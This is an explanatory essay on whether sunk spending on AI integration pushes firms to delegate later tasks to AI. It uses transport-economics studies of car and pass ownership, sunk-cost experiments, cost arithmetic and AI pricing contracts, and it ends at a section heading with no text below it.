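# How sunk investments in AI integration make delegation the default for later tasks

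## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI integration means connecting an AI system to an organisation's records, software and procedures so that it can carry out tasks there. An office worker can use a chatbot without integration by pasting in a document and copying out the answer. An integrated system reads the customer's file itself, drafts a reply in the firm's template and, where the firm allows it, sends the reply. Integration takes money and staff time, much of it spent before the system completes a useful task.

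The claim is that after a firm pays once to integrate AI, each new task goes to AI unless someone argues otherwise, even when a person would do it better. After integration, the people who want to keep a task with a person have to make the case, rather than those who want to use AI, and they don't make it when they are busy.

Car ownership is an everyday parallel. Someone buys a car for a good reason, such as a commute with no bus. A year later they have a meeting in a city centre, where the train would be quicker and parking is expensive, but they drive because the car is outside and they don't think to check the trains. Transport economists call such decisions "mode choice", and their studies of car owners are a natural place to test whether the purchase itself changes later trips. The parallel is imperfect in two ways. A car changes little in a year, whereas AI models improve, so a task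 that suited a person in spring may suit AI by autumn. Also, a driver usually pays for the car and chooses the trip, while in a firm one executive signs the contract and hundreds of other people decide which tasks to delegate.

An employer can also make delegation to AI the default on purpose. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an approach of moving people's jobs toward whatever AI cannot yet do. Under such a policy, AI gets the tasks it can do and people do the rest. An employer could adopt this policy without any sunk costs, which is one reason the claim is harder to test than it looks.

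### Costs, fit and over-delegation

A *fixed cost* does not depend on how many tasks the firm does. Connecting an AI system to an insurer's claims records costs the same whether the system then drafts ten letters or ten thousand. A *marginal cost* is the extra cost of one more task. For one more letter, it is the supplier's usage fee plus the time a clerk spends checking the draft.

A *sunk cost* is one the firm has already paid and cannot recover. Once the insurer pays the consultant who built the connection, that fee is sunk. A fixed cost is not always sunk. An annual software licence is a fixed cost, but next year's fee is not sunk, because the insurer can still decline to renew. If someone paid £30,000 for a car and could sell it for £22,000, only £8,000 of the price is sunk.

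*Delegation* means giving a task to AI to carry out, with or without a human check of the result. A clerk who asks AI to write a whole letter has delegated it, but one who asks only for a better opening line has not. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task, so it is more than splitting up work. If the insurer lets the system approve refunds below £50, it has given the system authority to spend money. Integration usually sets such permissions in advance and in bulk, so the system already has the authority when a new kind of task arrives.

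*Fit* is how well AI does a given task compared with the person who would otherwise do it, counting the cost of errors. Suppose 1 in 100 of a clerk's letters goes out with an error, compared with 3 in 100 of the AI system's letters, even after a check. If each wrong letter costs £200 to put right, errors cost the firm an average of £4 more per letter when it uses AI. The fit is poor, but delegation can still make sense if the AI letter is much cheaper to produce. If the clerk's time costs £10 per letter, and the AI letter costs 10p in fees and £1.50 in checking, the firm saves £8.40 on producing each letter, which is more than the £4 it loses to errors.

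*Over-delegation* means giving AI tasks that the organisation would be better off leaving to people. Take the same insurer and a letter to a customer who is threatening to sue, where a mistake costs £2,000. The saving is still £8.40, but the extra errors now cost £40 per letter. In general, delegation pays when

*c* + *h* + *pL* < *w* + *qL*

where *c* is the usage fee, *h* the cost of the human check, *w* the cost of the person's time, *L* the cost of an error, and *p* and *q* the chances that an error gets through from AI and from the person. With these invented figures the two sides are equal when an error costs £420. Below that the insurer should delegate, although its clerks write better letters; above it, it should not. The price of integration appears on neither side, since the insurer has paid it whichever way the letter goes.

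Much therefore depends on *L* and on how easily a person can catch mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues call these reversibility (a sent email, unlike a draft, cannot be deleted) and verifiability, and list both among the task features that should govern delegation. They argue that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence work can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

Tasks differ widely on these counts, even within one job. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had AI models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks by how far an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself, could take over each one. The models put only 2.4% at the top level, full delegation, and 47.6% at the next level, where the agent does substantial parts and a human step remains. The rest were rated lower. Managers' work ranked first for partial delegation but made up very little of the top level, where clerical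 work had by far the largest share. These ratings are AI models' opinions about written descriptions, with no trial against a person, so they measure fit only indirectly. If they are roughly right, one default for every task will be wrong for many of them.

### What integration buys

Firms integrating AI spend money on six main things. Data connections let the system reach the firm's records. Permissions determine what it may read, change and send, usually after a security review. Rewritten procedures change who does which step. Training teaches staff to use the system. Evaluation involves building test tasks with known answers to measure how well the system performs. Contracts cover licences and, often, a promise to spend a minimum amount.

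Firms can resell almost none of what they invest in AI integration. A connection to one insurer's claims records is worth nothing to another insurer. How much a firm can reuse depends on what it wants to do instead.

| What the firm paid for | Useful with another AI supplier? | Useful if people take the work back? |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Mostly, if they follow a common standard | Only the tidier records |
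| Permissions | The rules carry over; the security review of the supplier does not | Hardly |
| Rewritten procedures | Mostly | No; the firm has to restore the old ones |
| Training | General skill does, knowledge of one product does not | Hardly |
| Evaluation | Yes, and it helps to compare suppliers | Partly, as a test of staff work |
| Contracts | No | No; the firm owes the money until the term ends |

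Most of the investments that keep their value when a firm changes AI supplier would lose it if the firm gave the work back to people. A firm could therefore switch suppliers fairly easily but still find it costly to stop using AI. The rewritten procedures matter most here because they may also provide most of the benefit. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and the interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so the sample would miss firms that tried a reorganisation and then dropped AI altogether.

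### Three claims in one sentence

"Sunk investment makes delegation the default" combines three claims: that the firm uses AI more after integration, that it uses AI more than cost and quality justify, and that it cannot easily go back. Any of them can be true without the others. An office that sends all its meeting notes to AI, likes the result and could stop tomorrow is only using AI more. A complaints team that delegates its most delicate letters because a manager set a usage target is over-delegating, but it may stop as soon as the target is removed. A payroll department cannot easily go back if the last clerk who knew the manual process has retired, even if AI runs the payroll better than the clerk did.

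The least controversial claim is that integration increases AI use, since firms integrate AI in order to use it. Testing it requires comparing the number of delegated tasks before and after integration with the numbers in similar departments that integrated later. A before-and-after count alone would mislead, because models improved over the same months and the firms that expected most from AI probably integrated first. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it has built its workflows around AI and also sells it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents there outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1, and that the same employee's output rose as they took up new AI tools. This is strong evidence of growth in use, but producing more code and processing more contracts does not show whether AI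 was the right choice for each task.

**Over-delegation** has to be shown on individual tasks. Someone must have both AI and people do a sample of the same work, add up the time, checking and errors for each, as in the insurer's letters, and find that the firm keeps sending AI the tasks on which people have the lower total. I don't know of a way to show this from total output or overall satisfaction, because gains on easy tasks can hide losses on hard ones.

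Even a clear finding of this kind would not show that the earlier payment caused the over-delegation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows why with a simple mathematical argument. A worker chooses between doing a task and delegating it. The organisation gains from delegation only when the AI system is reliable enough. The worker also counts the effort saved, and so accepts a less reliable system. Whenever the task would take the worker any effort, there is a range of cases in which the worker delegates and the organisation loses. The argument does not depend on what the firm paid for integration, since the clerk who saves a quarter of an hour on the angry customer's letter does not pay the £2,000. To show that the investment caused over-delegation, a researcher would need to compare firms or teams that paid different amounts for the same tool, with the same running costs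 and quality, and find that those that paid more used it more.

The claim implies that delegation is hard to reverse. Continued use is weak evidence of this, because a firm may keep using AI after a bad quarter simply because it is still cheaper. Better evidence comes from cases where the supplier raises its price, the system fails at something important, or a task turns out to suit people after all. In those cases, we can check whether the task returns to people, how long that takes and what it costs. *Lock-in* means staying with a choice because leaving costs more than the better alternative would gain. *Hysteresis* means that a state outlasts its cause, as when a firm adopts AI because it is cheap and keeps it after it has become expensive. There is some reason to expect firms to pull back instead. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes a common sequence in which management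 mandates AI use because of good test scores, quality incidents follow, trust erodes, and staff quietly restrict AI to the tasks where they consider it safe. If firms usually follow this sequence, over-delegation is temporary.

### How much work businesses hand over whole

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic classifies large samples of Claude use, gives some idea of the scale. The index classes use as "automated" when Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, and "augmented" when the user learns from Claude, works through drafts with it or asks it for feedback. Business use appears mostly in traffic through the API, the interface that a company's own software uses to send requests to Claude. Much of that traffic is integrated use in the sense above.

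Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that about three-quarters of this API traffic was automated in November 2025, compared with less than half of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service. About 64% of API traffic was "directive", the most hands-off kind, in which the user states the task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth, compared with 32% on Claude.ai. In the next edition, which used data from February 2026, Anthropic reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" since November, so today's share may well be lower than three-quarters.

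The newest edition, from June 2026, is more informative about how people delegate. Anthropic scored how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared Claude Code, a tool in which Claude carries out long tasks, with the chat service and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and its average score across all conversations was 0.37 points higher there. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Among conversations that ran on the same model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the researchers think the product probably matters more than the model.

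The Index's closest evidence for the claim about integration is that people delegate the same work to the same model more fully when they use a tool built for delegation. But people choose their tool, and someone who already means to hand over a whole blog post has good reason to open Claude Code. The comparison cannot separate that intention from the effect of the tool.

In the February data, however, longer use went with less delegation, at least among individuals with chat accounts. People who had signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a bare instruction, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Individual users have not rewritten procedures or signed a company contract. The longer-term group may also exclude people who found Claude useless and left.

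The API figures also have weaknesses. Each record is one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a back-and-forth exchange can look like a series of bare commands. Claude itself classifies the records. The Index covers only one supplier's users, and the API sample leaves out companies that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

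## Why a tool already paid for wins the next task

People who own a car drive more than people who don't, but some of them bought it because they had a lot of driving to do. This makes it hard for transport economists to measure how much owning a car increases driving, and Anthropic has the same difficulty with Claude Code. The economists' methods apply fairly well to AI, since in both cases one large investment comes first and many small choices follow.

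### Buy the car, buy the pass, choose the trip

*Travel mode choices in a greening market* (van Dijk, Farsi and Weber, 2020) describes a sequence of travel decisions in Switzerland. A household buys a car every few years, decides on a public transport pass once or a few times a year, and chooses how to travel every day. In *Travel Demand*, Small and Verhoef (2007) also order travel decisions by how long people need to change them, but warn that people don't make them one at a time. For example, a commuter who buys a pass already has next month's trips in mind. Firms make decisions about AI in a similar order. They integrate a system every few years, renew the licence each year, and decide task by task who does the work.

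For the choice of how to make a given trip, economists usually use the *logit model*. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, start from a traveller who picks the option she values most. A researcher can measure some of what she values, such as price and travel time, but can't see the rest, such as a heavy suitcase or a dislike of buses. If the unseen part varies independently from option to option and follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance that she takes the train rather than the car is

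*P*(train) = exp *V*(train) / (exp *V*(train) + exp *V*(car))

where *V* is a score for the measurable part, and exp *V* means 2.718 raised to the power *V*. Options with equal scores have equal chances. A further option, such as cycling, adds another term below the line.

Van Dijk and colleagues estimated how much each factor affects the score, using answers from about a thousand Swiss survey respondents. In the simplest version of their model, each franc of trip cost lowers an option's score by 0.050 and each minute of travel lowers it by 0.020, so travellers mind one franc about as much as two and a half minutes. Counting only cost and time, a trip that costs 8 francs and takes 40 minutes by car scores −1.2. If the same trip costs 12 francs and takes 50 minutes by train, the train scores −1.6 and has a 40% chance of being chosen over the car.

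If the traveller buys the Swiss national pass, one more train trip costs her nothing. The train's score rises to −1.0 and the chance that she takes it rises to 55%. The pass costs about 4,000 francs a year, according to Loder and Axhausen (2018), in *Mobility tools and use*. The calculation leaves out that price because she has paid it whether she takes this train or not.

Travel time still matters. If the train takes two hours instead of 50 minutes, the chance of taking it is 14% without the pass and 23% with it. The pass makes the train more likely on every trip, but a pass holder who fits the model still drives on most trips when the train is that slow.

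Integration also adds to the options a clerk can choose from. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire call the options open to a person her *choice set*, and note that a driving licence determines whether driving is in it. Integration puts AI in a clerk's choice set for every letter, at a low cost per letter. How well the AI fits then affects her choice, as travel time affects whether a traveller takes the train.

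The logit model can overstate how often people choose one of several similar options. Suppose a clerk splits her letters evenly between herself and one AI model, and the firm then adds a second, nearly identical model. The formula gives each of the three options a third, so the clerk's share falls from a half to a third, although she gained almost nothing new. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire show the same error with three equally fast routes, two of which overlap almost entirely. Researchers correct it by grouping similar options and modelling the choice between groups separately. Without that correction, an estimate would overstate how much work an extra AI tool takes from people.

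### Owners use what they own

Surveys consistently find that people travel more by the mode of transport they have paid for. Loder and Axhausen analysed one-day travel diaries from 52,476 adults in a 2010 Swiss survey. Adults who always had a car available made 1.66 car trips a day, compared with 0.49 for everyone else. Season-ticket holders made 0.70 public transport trips a day, compared with 0.09 for people without one.

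In *Pre-commitment and usage*, Axhausen, Simma and Golob (2000) used a smaller Swiss survey of 867 adults that also covered people who own both a car and a pass.

| What the person owned | Kilometres driven a year | Public transport trips a week |
|---|---|---|
| Car, no pass | 16,090 | 0.71 |
| Car and national pass | 6,720 | 7.19 |
| National pass, no car | 720 | 11.21 |
| Neither | 1,100 | 2.37 |

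Car owners with a national pass drove less than half as far as car owners without any pass. Few respondents had a national pass, so the figures for that group are rough. Still, people who have paid for both a car and a pass clearly use both, and a firm that integrates AI and keeps its clerks is in a similar position.

Axhausen and colleagues describe cars and passes as commitments, in which people pay a large sum once and then little or nothing for each use. *Structures of commitment in mode use* (Simma and Axhausen, 2001) compares these commitments in Switzerland, Germany and Great Britain. Simma and Axhausen (2003) found that, among German and Dutch travellers, owning a car or a pass affects use of that mode more than use of the other, and that the two modes substitute for each other.

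This can happen without anyone making a mistake. People who expect to take the train every day buy passes, and because a pass makes each trip free, they have a good reason to take a few more. Axhausen and colleagues note that cause can run both ways, since owning a car leads to more driving and people who drive a lot are more likely to buy a car. Van Dijk and colleagues add that studies comparing owners with non-owners often leave out owners' lower marginal cost, and so can't be used to distinguish a sensible response to that cost from an irrational attachment. Researchers have separately studied, in Switzerland and Singapore, whether paying more for a car makes its owner drive more.

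For the same reasons, an insurer that sends 100,000 similar letters a year is more likely to integrate AI than a law office that sends 300. After that, AI actually is cheaper for most of the insurer's letters.

### Costs that drivers leave out

To choose well for each trip, a driver needs to know roughly what it costs, but many drivers don't know even the yearly total. For *Underestimation of the costs of owning and running a car*, Joachim Shier, Timmons and Lunn (2026) asked roughly 800 Irish motorists to guess what their car had cost them in the past year, excluding the purchase price, and then took them through a detailed list of expenses. The median guess was €2,000, the median itemised total was €2,923, and 72% guessed too low.

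Andor, Gerster and colleagues (2020), in *Running a car costs much more than people think*, found a similar gap in Germany. They surveyed more than 6,000 car owners, who underestimated their costs by an average of €161 a month, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Driving lessons*. Joachim Shier and colleagues report that 96% of those owners considered fuel in their estimates, but only 15% considered all of fuel, depreciation, repairs, and insurance and taxes.

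A driver can ignore some of these costs when choosing between the car and the train. Insurance and tax are due whether or not she makes the trip, although they matter when she is deciding whether to keep the car. Tyre, servicing and parking costs rise with use, so a driver who forgets them will think each trip is cheaper than it is. Joachim Shier and colleagues suggest that underestimating costs may make drivers less responsive to prices, but they did not test whether it leads people to drive more.

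People who greatly underestimate what their car costs may still be right to own one. Moody, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *The value of car ownership and use in the United States*, estimated that people in four US metropolitan areas would need to be paid $11,197 on average to give up their car for a year. Many owners would probably keep their car even if they knew exactly what it cost.

AI's usage fee is easy to see and to compare with a salary. The time that staff spend checking drafts, rewriting poor ones and calming annoyed customers is harder to count, because it is spread in small pieces across many people's days. Eric Helmer, chief technology officer of the software support company Rimini Street, says in TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?* that the total cost of AI is often two to three times higher than firms first project. A firm that counts only the fee will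 underestimate the cost of every task it delegates, probably by the most on tasks that suit AI badly, since those need the most rework. It will then delegate too much because its figure for the marginal cost is too low.

### The arithmetic of 100,000 letters

Suppose a firm pays $600,000 to integrate AI and uses it to answer 100,000 customer letters. A letter costs $3.50 when AI writes it, including a human check, and $9 when a person writes it. Integration adds $6 per letter, which brings the full cost of an AI letter to $9.50, so the project loses 50 cents a letter, or $50,000. At a saving of $5.50 a letter before integration costs, the firm would have needed about 109,000 letters to break even.

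On these figures the firm should not have started. Once it has paid, however, it should use the system, as the totals show.

| What the firm does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Never integrates; people write every letter | $900,000 |
| Integrates; AI writes every letter | $950,000 |
| Integrates, then has people write every letter | $1,500,000 |

A manager who regrets the project and gives all the letters back to people increases the loss from $50,000 to $600,000, because each letter sent to AI still saves $5.50 and the $600,000 is already spent, whoever writes the letters.

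These totals assume that AI and people write equally good letters. If they don't, the rule for the insurer's letters applies here too, and people should keep writing only the letters on which AI's errors are expected to cost over $5.50 more than their own.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the letters are delicate, and that errors cost an average of $20 more per letter when AI writes them. The other 90,000 turn out equally well either way. If people write the delicate letters, the firm gives up $55,000 in savings but avoids $200,000 in errors, which leaves it $145,000 better off than if it delegated everything. Someone who compares costs letter by letter will therefore have people write the delicate ones, however cheap the AI system is to run. Low marginal cost makes AI the usual choice, here for nine letters in ten, but it does not explain why a firm would delegate a task regardless of whether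 AI suits it.

If the firm's reports include production costs but leave out the cost of errors, keeping the delicate letters with people appears to raise the project's loss from $50,000 to $105,000. A manager who has to defend the project then has a reason to send those letters to AI.

A firm's accounting can also lead to too little delegation, if it treats the sunk cost of integration as a marginal one. To recover that cost, the firm might charge its departments the full $9.50 for each AI letter, and departments would then prefer people at $9. If half the letters went back to people, the firm would have to charge $15.50 for each remaining AI letter to recover the same sum, and more departments would switch to people.

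Integration also has continuing costs. Staff need new training, the firm changes its templates, and a model update can break a working procedure. The specialists TechTarget interviewed count such work as an operating cost. If upkeep comes to $150,000 a year, the firm should include it when deciding each year whether to keep the system. Upkeep does not affect whether to use the system for a single letter, since the firm pays for it either way.

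Some firms compare the cost of AI with the cost of human labour before they pay for a system. Helmer's team assessed whether AI could cut the time a beverage distributor took to set up a new customer from two weeks to less than half a day. The projected cost was about the same as three years of labour for the team already doing the work, and the distributor's chief information officer kept the human process. If the distributor had already paid for the system, AI would probably have been the cheaper choice for nearly every new customer.

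### What one more task adds to the bill

The $3.50 for an AI letter includes the supplier's fee, and the contract determines how much of that fee varies with the number of letters. Under *flat pricing*, the firm pays the same however much it uses the tool. Under *metered pricing*, it pays for each unit of use, usually the *token*, a small piece of text. Suppose metered tokens cost $1 a letter and the human check costs the other $2.50.

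| Contract | Fee for one more letter | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per user (a "seat"), within its usage limit | $0 | $6.50 |
| Prepaid commitment, not yet used up | $0 | $6.50 |
| Metered tokens | $1 | $5.50 |
| Payment per resolved case | The agreed fee if AI settles the matter, otherwise $0 | Depends on the fee |

A firm with flat seats should keep a letter with a person only if the AI's extra errors would cost more than $6.50. For a firm that pays by the token, the threshold is $5.50. The contract makes little difference for letters because checking them costs more than the tokens. It would matter much more for a long task if an AI agent used $30 of tokens and a person then spent five minutes checking the result.

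Two kinds of prepaid contract are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm has promised to spend $20,000 a month and has used $12,000 so far. One more letter costs it nothing extra, because it loses whatever it has not spent by the end of the month. Another firm buys $20,000 of credits and tops them up whenever they run out. Each letter brings its next purchase closer, so the marginal price is the ordinary token price, even though the firm has already paid for the credits.

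A firm that pays per resolved case has a reason to let AI try every case first, even those poorly suited to it, because the firm pays nothing for failed attempts. Each failure still wastes the customer's time and requires an employee to take over. The firm and the supplier also have to agree on what counts as resolved. If the definition includes customers who stop replying, the firm may pay for cases in which AI drove people away.

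During 2026, the large suppliers moved many business customers towards usage-based billing. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported in April that Anthropic was replacing fixed subscriptions with charges per token and a compulsory monthly spending commitment based on its own estimate of the customer's use. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee now covers access only, and Anthropic charges for every token at its standard rates. Customers who sign up without a salesperson buy credits in advance, and their use stops when the credits run out. Those with a negotiated contract receive a monthly invoice. Companies on older flat-fee seats switch at their next renewal.

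Microsoft combines the two approaches. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026) describes a fixed licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that covers everyday drafting, summarising and analysis, and separate metered credits for agents that work for longer. From 1 December 2026, new Copilot Business licences sold through Microsoft's partners have metered credits switched on by default, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 per user per month.

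OpenAI has kept flat seats for smaller customers. Large companies have agreements billed either by credit or in dollars by the token (*Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*). The Business plan costs $20 or $100 per user per month on annual terms, with usage limits that customers can extend by buying credits. In April, OpenAI announced purely metered seats for Codex, its coding agent (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026), but in June it stopped offering new metered seats on the Business plan. For people on a flat Business seat, one more task adds nothing to the bill until they reach the limit.

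Salesforce, the customer-service software company, sells its AI agents by credit, conversation, user or resolved case, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

Frontier attributes the shift to metering to suppliers' costs. Opening a spreadsheet more often costs the software company almost nothing, but the cost of an agent's task depends on the model, how much company data it reads, how long it runs and which tools it uses. Discounts also vary by supplier. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic had taken a hard line on discounts once customers used up the tokens they had bought, while OpenAI was more flexible. A firm's marginal price can therefore rise from zero to more than it expected.

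On a metered contract, AI resembles a car more than a rail pass, with the seat fee as the registration and the tokens as the fuel. But the clerk who sends a letter to AI usually doesn't see the bill, which goes to the finance department, so her own marginal price is zero under every contract in the table. *Making public transport irresistible?*, by Busch-Geertsema, Lanzendorf and Klinner, studies state employees in the German state of Hesse who have a free public transport ticket. They are in much the same position, because their employer has paid and each trip costs them nothing. A firm can pass some of the price on by giving each user a spending cap. The cap works much like a price, because a clerk who is close to it has to save tokens for the tasks where they help most.

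Economists who have studied flat fees for telephone calls, internet access and gyms use the term *flat-rate bias* for the tendency to choose a flat fee when paying per use would have been cheaper. Customers may overestimate how much they will use, want to avoid a surprise bill, or dislike having a meter running. Some also want the fee to push them to use the service. Van Dijk and colleagues discuss gym memberships among *commitment devices*, which people use to tie themselves to a choice in advance.

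All four motives could lead a firm to buy flat AI seats, and the wish to get staff started is probably a common one. But paying in advance is not enough to make a tool the default. Many gym members pay every month and rarely go, and an employee with a paid seat may likewise never open the tool.

There is better evidence that people respond to the price of one more use. Joachim Shier and colleagues cite studies of cities that introduced congestion charges, taxed workplace parking or ended free parking, and report that these measures reduced car use. Drivers paid the new charges themselves. If clerks respond similarly, metering should make them more selective, but only where the firm shows them the price. Even then, the effect on the letters would be small. A clerk who sees the $1 fee and counts the cost of errors would take back the letters whose extra errors cost between $5.50 and $6.50,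 but the delicate letters, at $20 each, should stay with people under either contract.

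## Does having paid more make people use a thing more?

A clerk who compares costs letter by letter ignores what the firm paid for integration. If she gives more letters to AI because the firm paid more, she shows the *sunk-cost effect*, which is using something more because more was paid for it, when the cost and benefit of using it have not changed.

Suppose two insurers run the same AI system on the same kinds of letters at the same fee per letter. One paid $600,000 for integration and the other $300,000, only because its consultant charged less. If the first insurer delegates more, the larger payment is the likely reason.

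Ordinary price differences rarely isolate the effect of having paid more. A high price puts off people who would use the product little, which economists call *screening*. Buyers may also take a high price as a sign of quality, and paying it leaves them less money for alternatives. The best studies therefore change the price at random after the buyer has agreed to buy.

### Mental accounts and wasted dinners

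The usual explanation for the effect is *mental accounting*. People open a mental account when they pay for something, and they dislike closing it at a loss. Someone who buys a season ticket and never goes has lost the whole price, and each visit makes the loss feel smaller. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) trace this dislike to a wish not to appear wasteful.

In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, a man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one. When a blizzard begins, the winner wants to stay at home, but the friend wants to go because he has paid $12. One possible reason comes from *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, which holds that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before.

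Suppose the pain of losing *x* dollars is √*x*, sitting in the storm is as bad as losing $16, and the game gives 4 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket doesn't mind whether he goes, because the storm causes 4 units of pain. A friend who paid $9 for his ticket suffers 3 units of pain if he stays at home. If he goes, the ticket and the storm together feel like losing $25, which is 5 units of pain, and the game reduces that to 1. So he goes, and a more expensive ticket would make him more inclined to go. In the same way, a manager who paid $600,000 for an AI system may put up with poor letters that she would not accept from a free one.

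Arkes and Blumer also asked 89 students to imagine that they had bought a TV dinner for $3 and then an identical one for $5, because a friend was coming to eat. The friend cancels, both dinners are hot, and one has to be thrown away. Most students (66) had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. Because the dinners were identical, those 21 lost nothing by letting the past price decide. Past spending would need a stronger effect to make someone choose the worse of two options.

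Another of their questions tested this, but the answers are hard to interpret. Students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they would enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip. When other students imagined they had won the choice of trips in a radio contest and paid nothing, 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip, so money already spent can't explain most of its appeal. The students may have trusted the price over the statement that they would enjoy the cheaper trip more.

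### Theatre seats and gym visits

Arkes and Blumer's best-known experiment used real money and the first 60 people who came to the Ohio University theatre's ticket window to buy a season ticket in 1982. After each buyer asked for a ticket, the seller charged the full $15, $13 or $8, in an order randomised beforehand, and explained any discount as a promotion. Once they had their tickets, all the buyers could see each play at no further charge. The researchers left out six people who had bought as couples and counted the colour-coded ticket stubs of the other 54 to measure attendance.

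| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets on average in the first half of the season than people who paid less. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Price had no statistically significant effect on attendance over the whole season. The first-half differences are significant only in a one-tailed test, meaning a test for an effect in one direction. People who paid $13 used about as many tickets as people who paid $8. If the money already spent drove attendance, that $5 gap should have mattered more than the $2 gap between $15 and $13. Buyers may have reacted to getting any discount, perhaps because a promotion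 made the plays seem less desirable.

Gourville and Soman (1998), in *Payment Depreciation*, offer a reason why the difference disappeared after half a season. They argue that people gradually get used to a past cost, so it influences them less and less. Members of an athletic club who paid every six months came most often in the month they paid, and less in each month after. The Wilson Quarterly's *Feel the Pain* describes a later article by the same researchers, in which health club members who paid monthly went more regularly than those who paid once a year.

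That article also covers a Shakespeare festival. Fewer than 1% of people who bought tickets to individual plays failed to turn up, compared with 21.5% of people who paid in advance for all four. Buyers chose their own tickets, so screening may explain much of the gap. Someone who buys a ticket to a particular play wants to see it, but someone who buys all four may never have cared for one of them. A payment can also remind people that they belong to a gym.

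If the effect of past payments fades this way, a single integration fee from two years ago should have little influence on whether people delegate today's letters. A monthly invoice would renew the feeling of having paid, but only for the people who see it.

### Eight thousand cars in Singapore

Ho, Png and Reza (2017), in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars*, looked for the effect in a purchase that is much larger than a theatre ticket and is used for years. Singapore limits the number of cars by requiring a ten-year certificate to register a new one, and it auctions these certificates twice a month. Buyers also pay a registration fee based on the car's import price. Owners who take a car off the road early get back part of both payments, but never the first 20% of the certificate price or the first 25% of the fee. In the study, the average certificate cost S$27,000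 and the average fee was S$47,000, so buyers lost about S$17,000 as soon as they registered the car. Auction prices vary widely over time, so people who bought similar cars in different years lost very different amounts.

The researchers obtained odometer readings from service visits for 8,264 cars of one brand, sold between 2000 and 2013. In their model, an owner feels a burden that grows with the money she has lost and shrinks as she drives. The burden leads her to drive more in the early months, and the extra driving falls steadily to zero at the end of a fixed period. Four years fitted the data best. The extra driving in month *t*, in kilometres, is then

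1.77 × *S* × (49 − *t*)

where *S* is the sunk cost in units of S$10,000. An owner who lost S$10,000 more drives 85 km more in the first month, 44 km more in month 24 and 2 km more in month 48. The average is 43 km a month, or 2.8% of normal driving.

Ho and colleagues express this as an *elasticity* of 0.048, so a 10% higher sunk cost goes with about 0.5% more driving. Between January 2009 and January 2013 the average sunk cost rose 116%, from S$11,278 to S$24,316. They apply the elasticity to the whole rise and associate it with 86 km, or 5.6%, more driving a month. Their per-dollar estimate gives a smaller increase, about 57 km. But they think the true effect on optional driving is larger, since owners have to commute whatever the car cost.

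Screening could also explain why people who paid more drive more. When certificates are expensive, people who would drive little don't buy cars, so the remaining buyers drive more on average even if the price they paid has no effect on them. To address this, Ho and colleagues measured how each car's monthly driving changed from one service visit to the next, which removes any constant difference between heavy and light drivers. Driving fell faster with age in cars with higher sunk costs, as their model predicts, whereas screening gives no particular reason for a faster fall. They also tested and rejected three more elaborate screening explanations, including one in which people buy at high prices because they temporarily need to drive a lot and then return to normal.

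Repeating the analysis for 962 cars in Hong Kong, where the government does not auction certificates, gave an elasticity of 0.099, measured against the full retail price. The equivalent figure for Singapore was 0.100. The effect in Hong Kong lasted about 20 months.

In a simpler analysis, Ho and colleagues found that driving was related to the money lost on the certificate but not to the money lost on the registration fee, although the average owner lost about twice as much on the fee. A driver who keeps a mental account should care about both losses. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that high prices may instead lead family and friends to share cars, so that there are fewer cars and each is driven farther. Ho and colleagues do not discuss sharing, and their comparison of each car with itself accounts for sharing that stays constant but not for sharing that declines as the car ages. They acknowledge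 that the sunk costs were not randomly assigned, so they can't completely exclude an unobserved cause.

Even taken at face value, the effect is small. If it carried over to AI, a firm that paid $1.2 million for integration instead of $600,000 would delegate roughly 3% to 5% more. The firm with 100,000 letters, which does best to give AI only the 90,000 routine ones, would also give it 3,000 to 4,500 delicate letters. It would lose $14.50 on each, or about $44,000 to $65,000 in total. That is a real cost, but the effect is too small to explain why a firm would delegate everything.

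### Studies that found no effect

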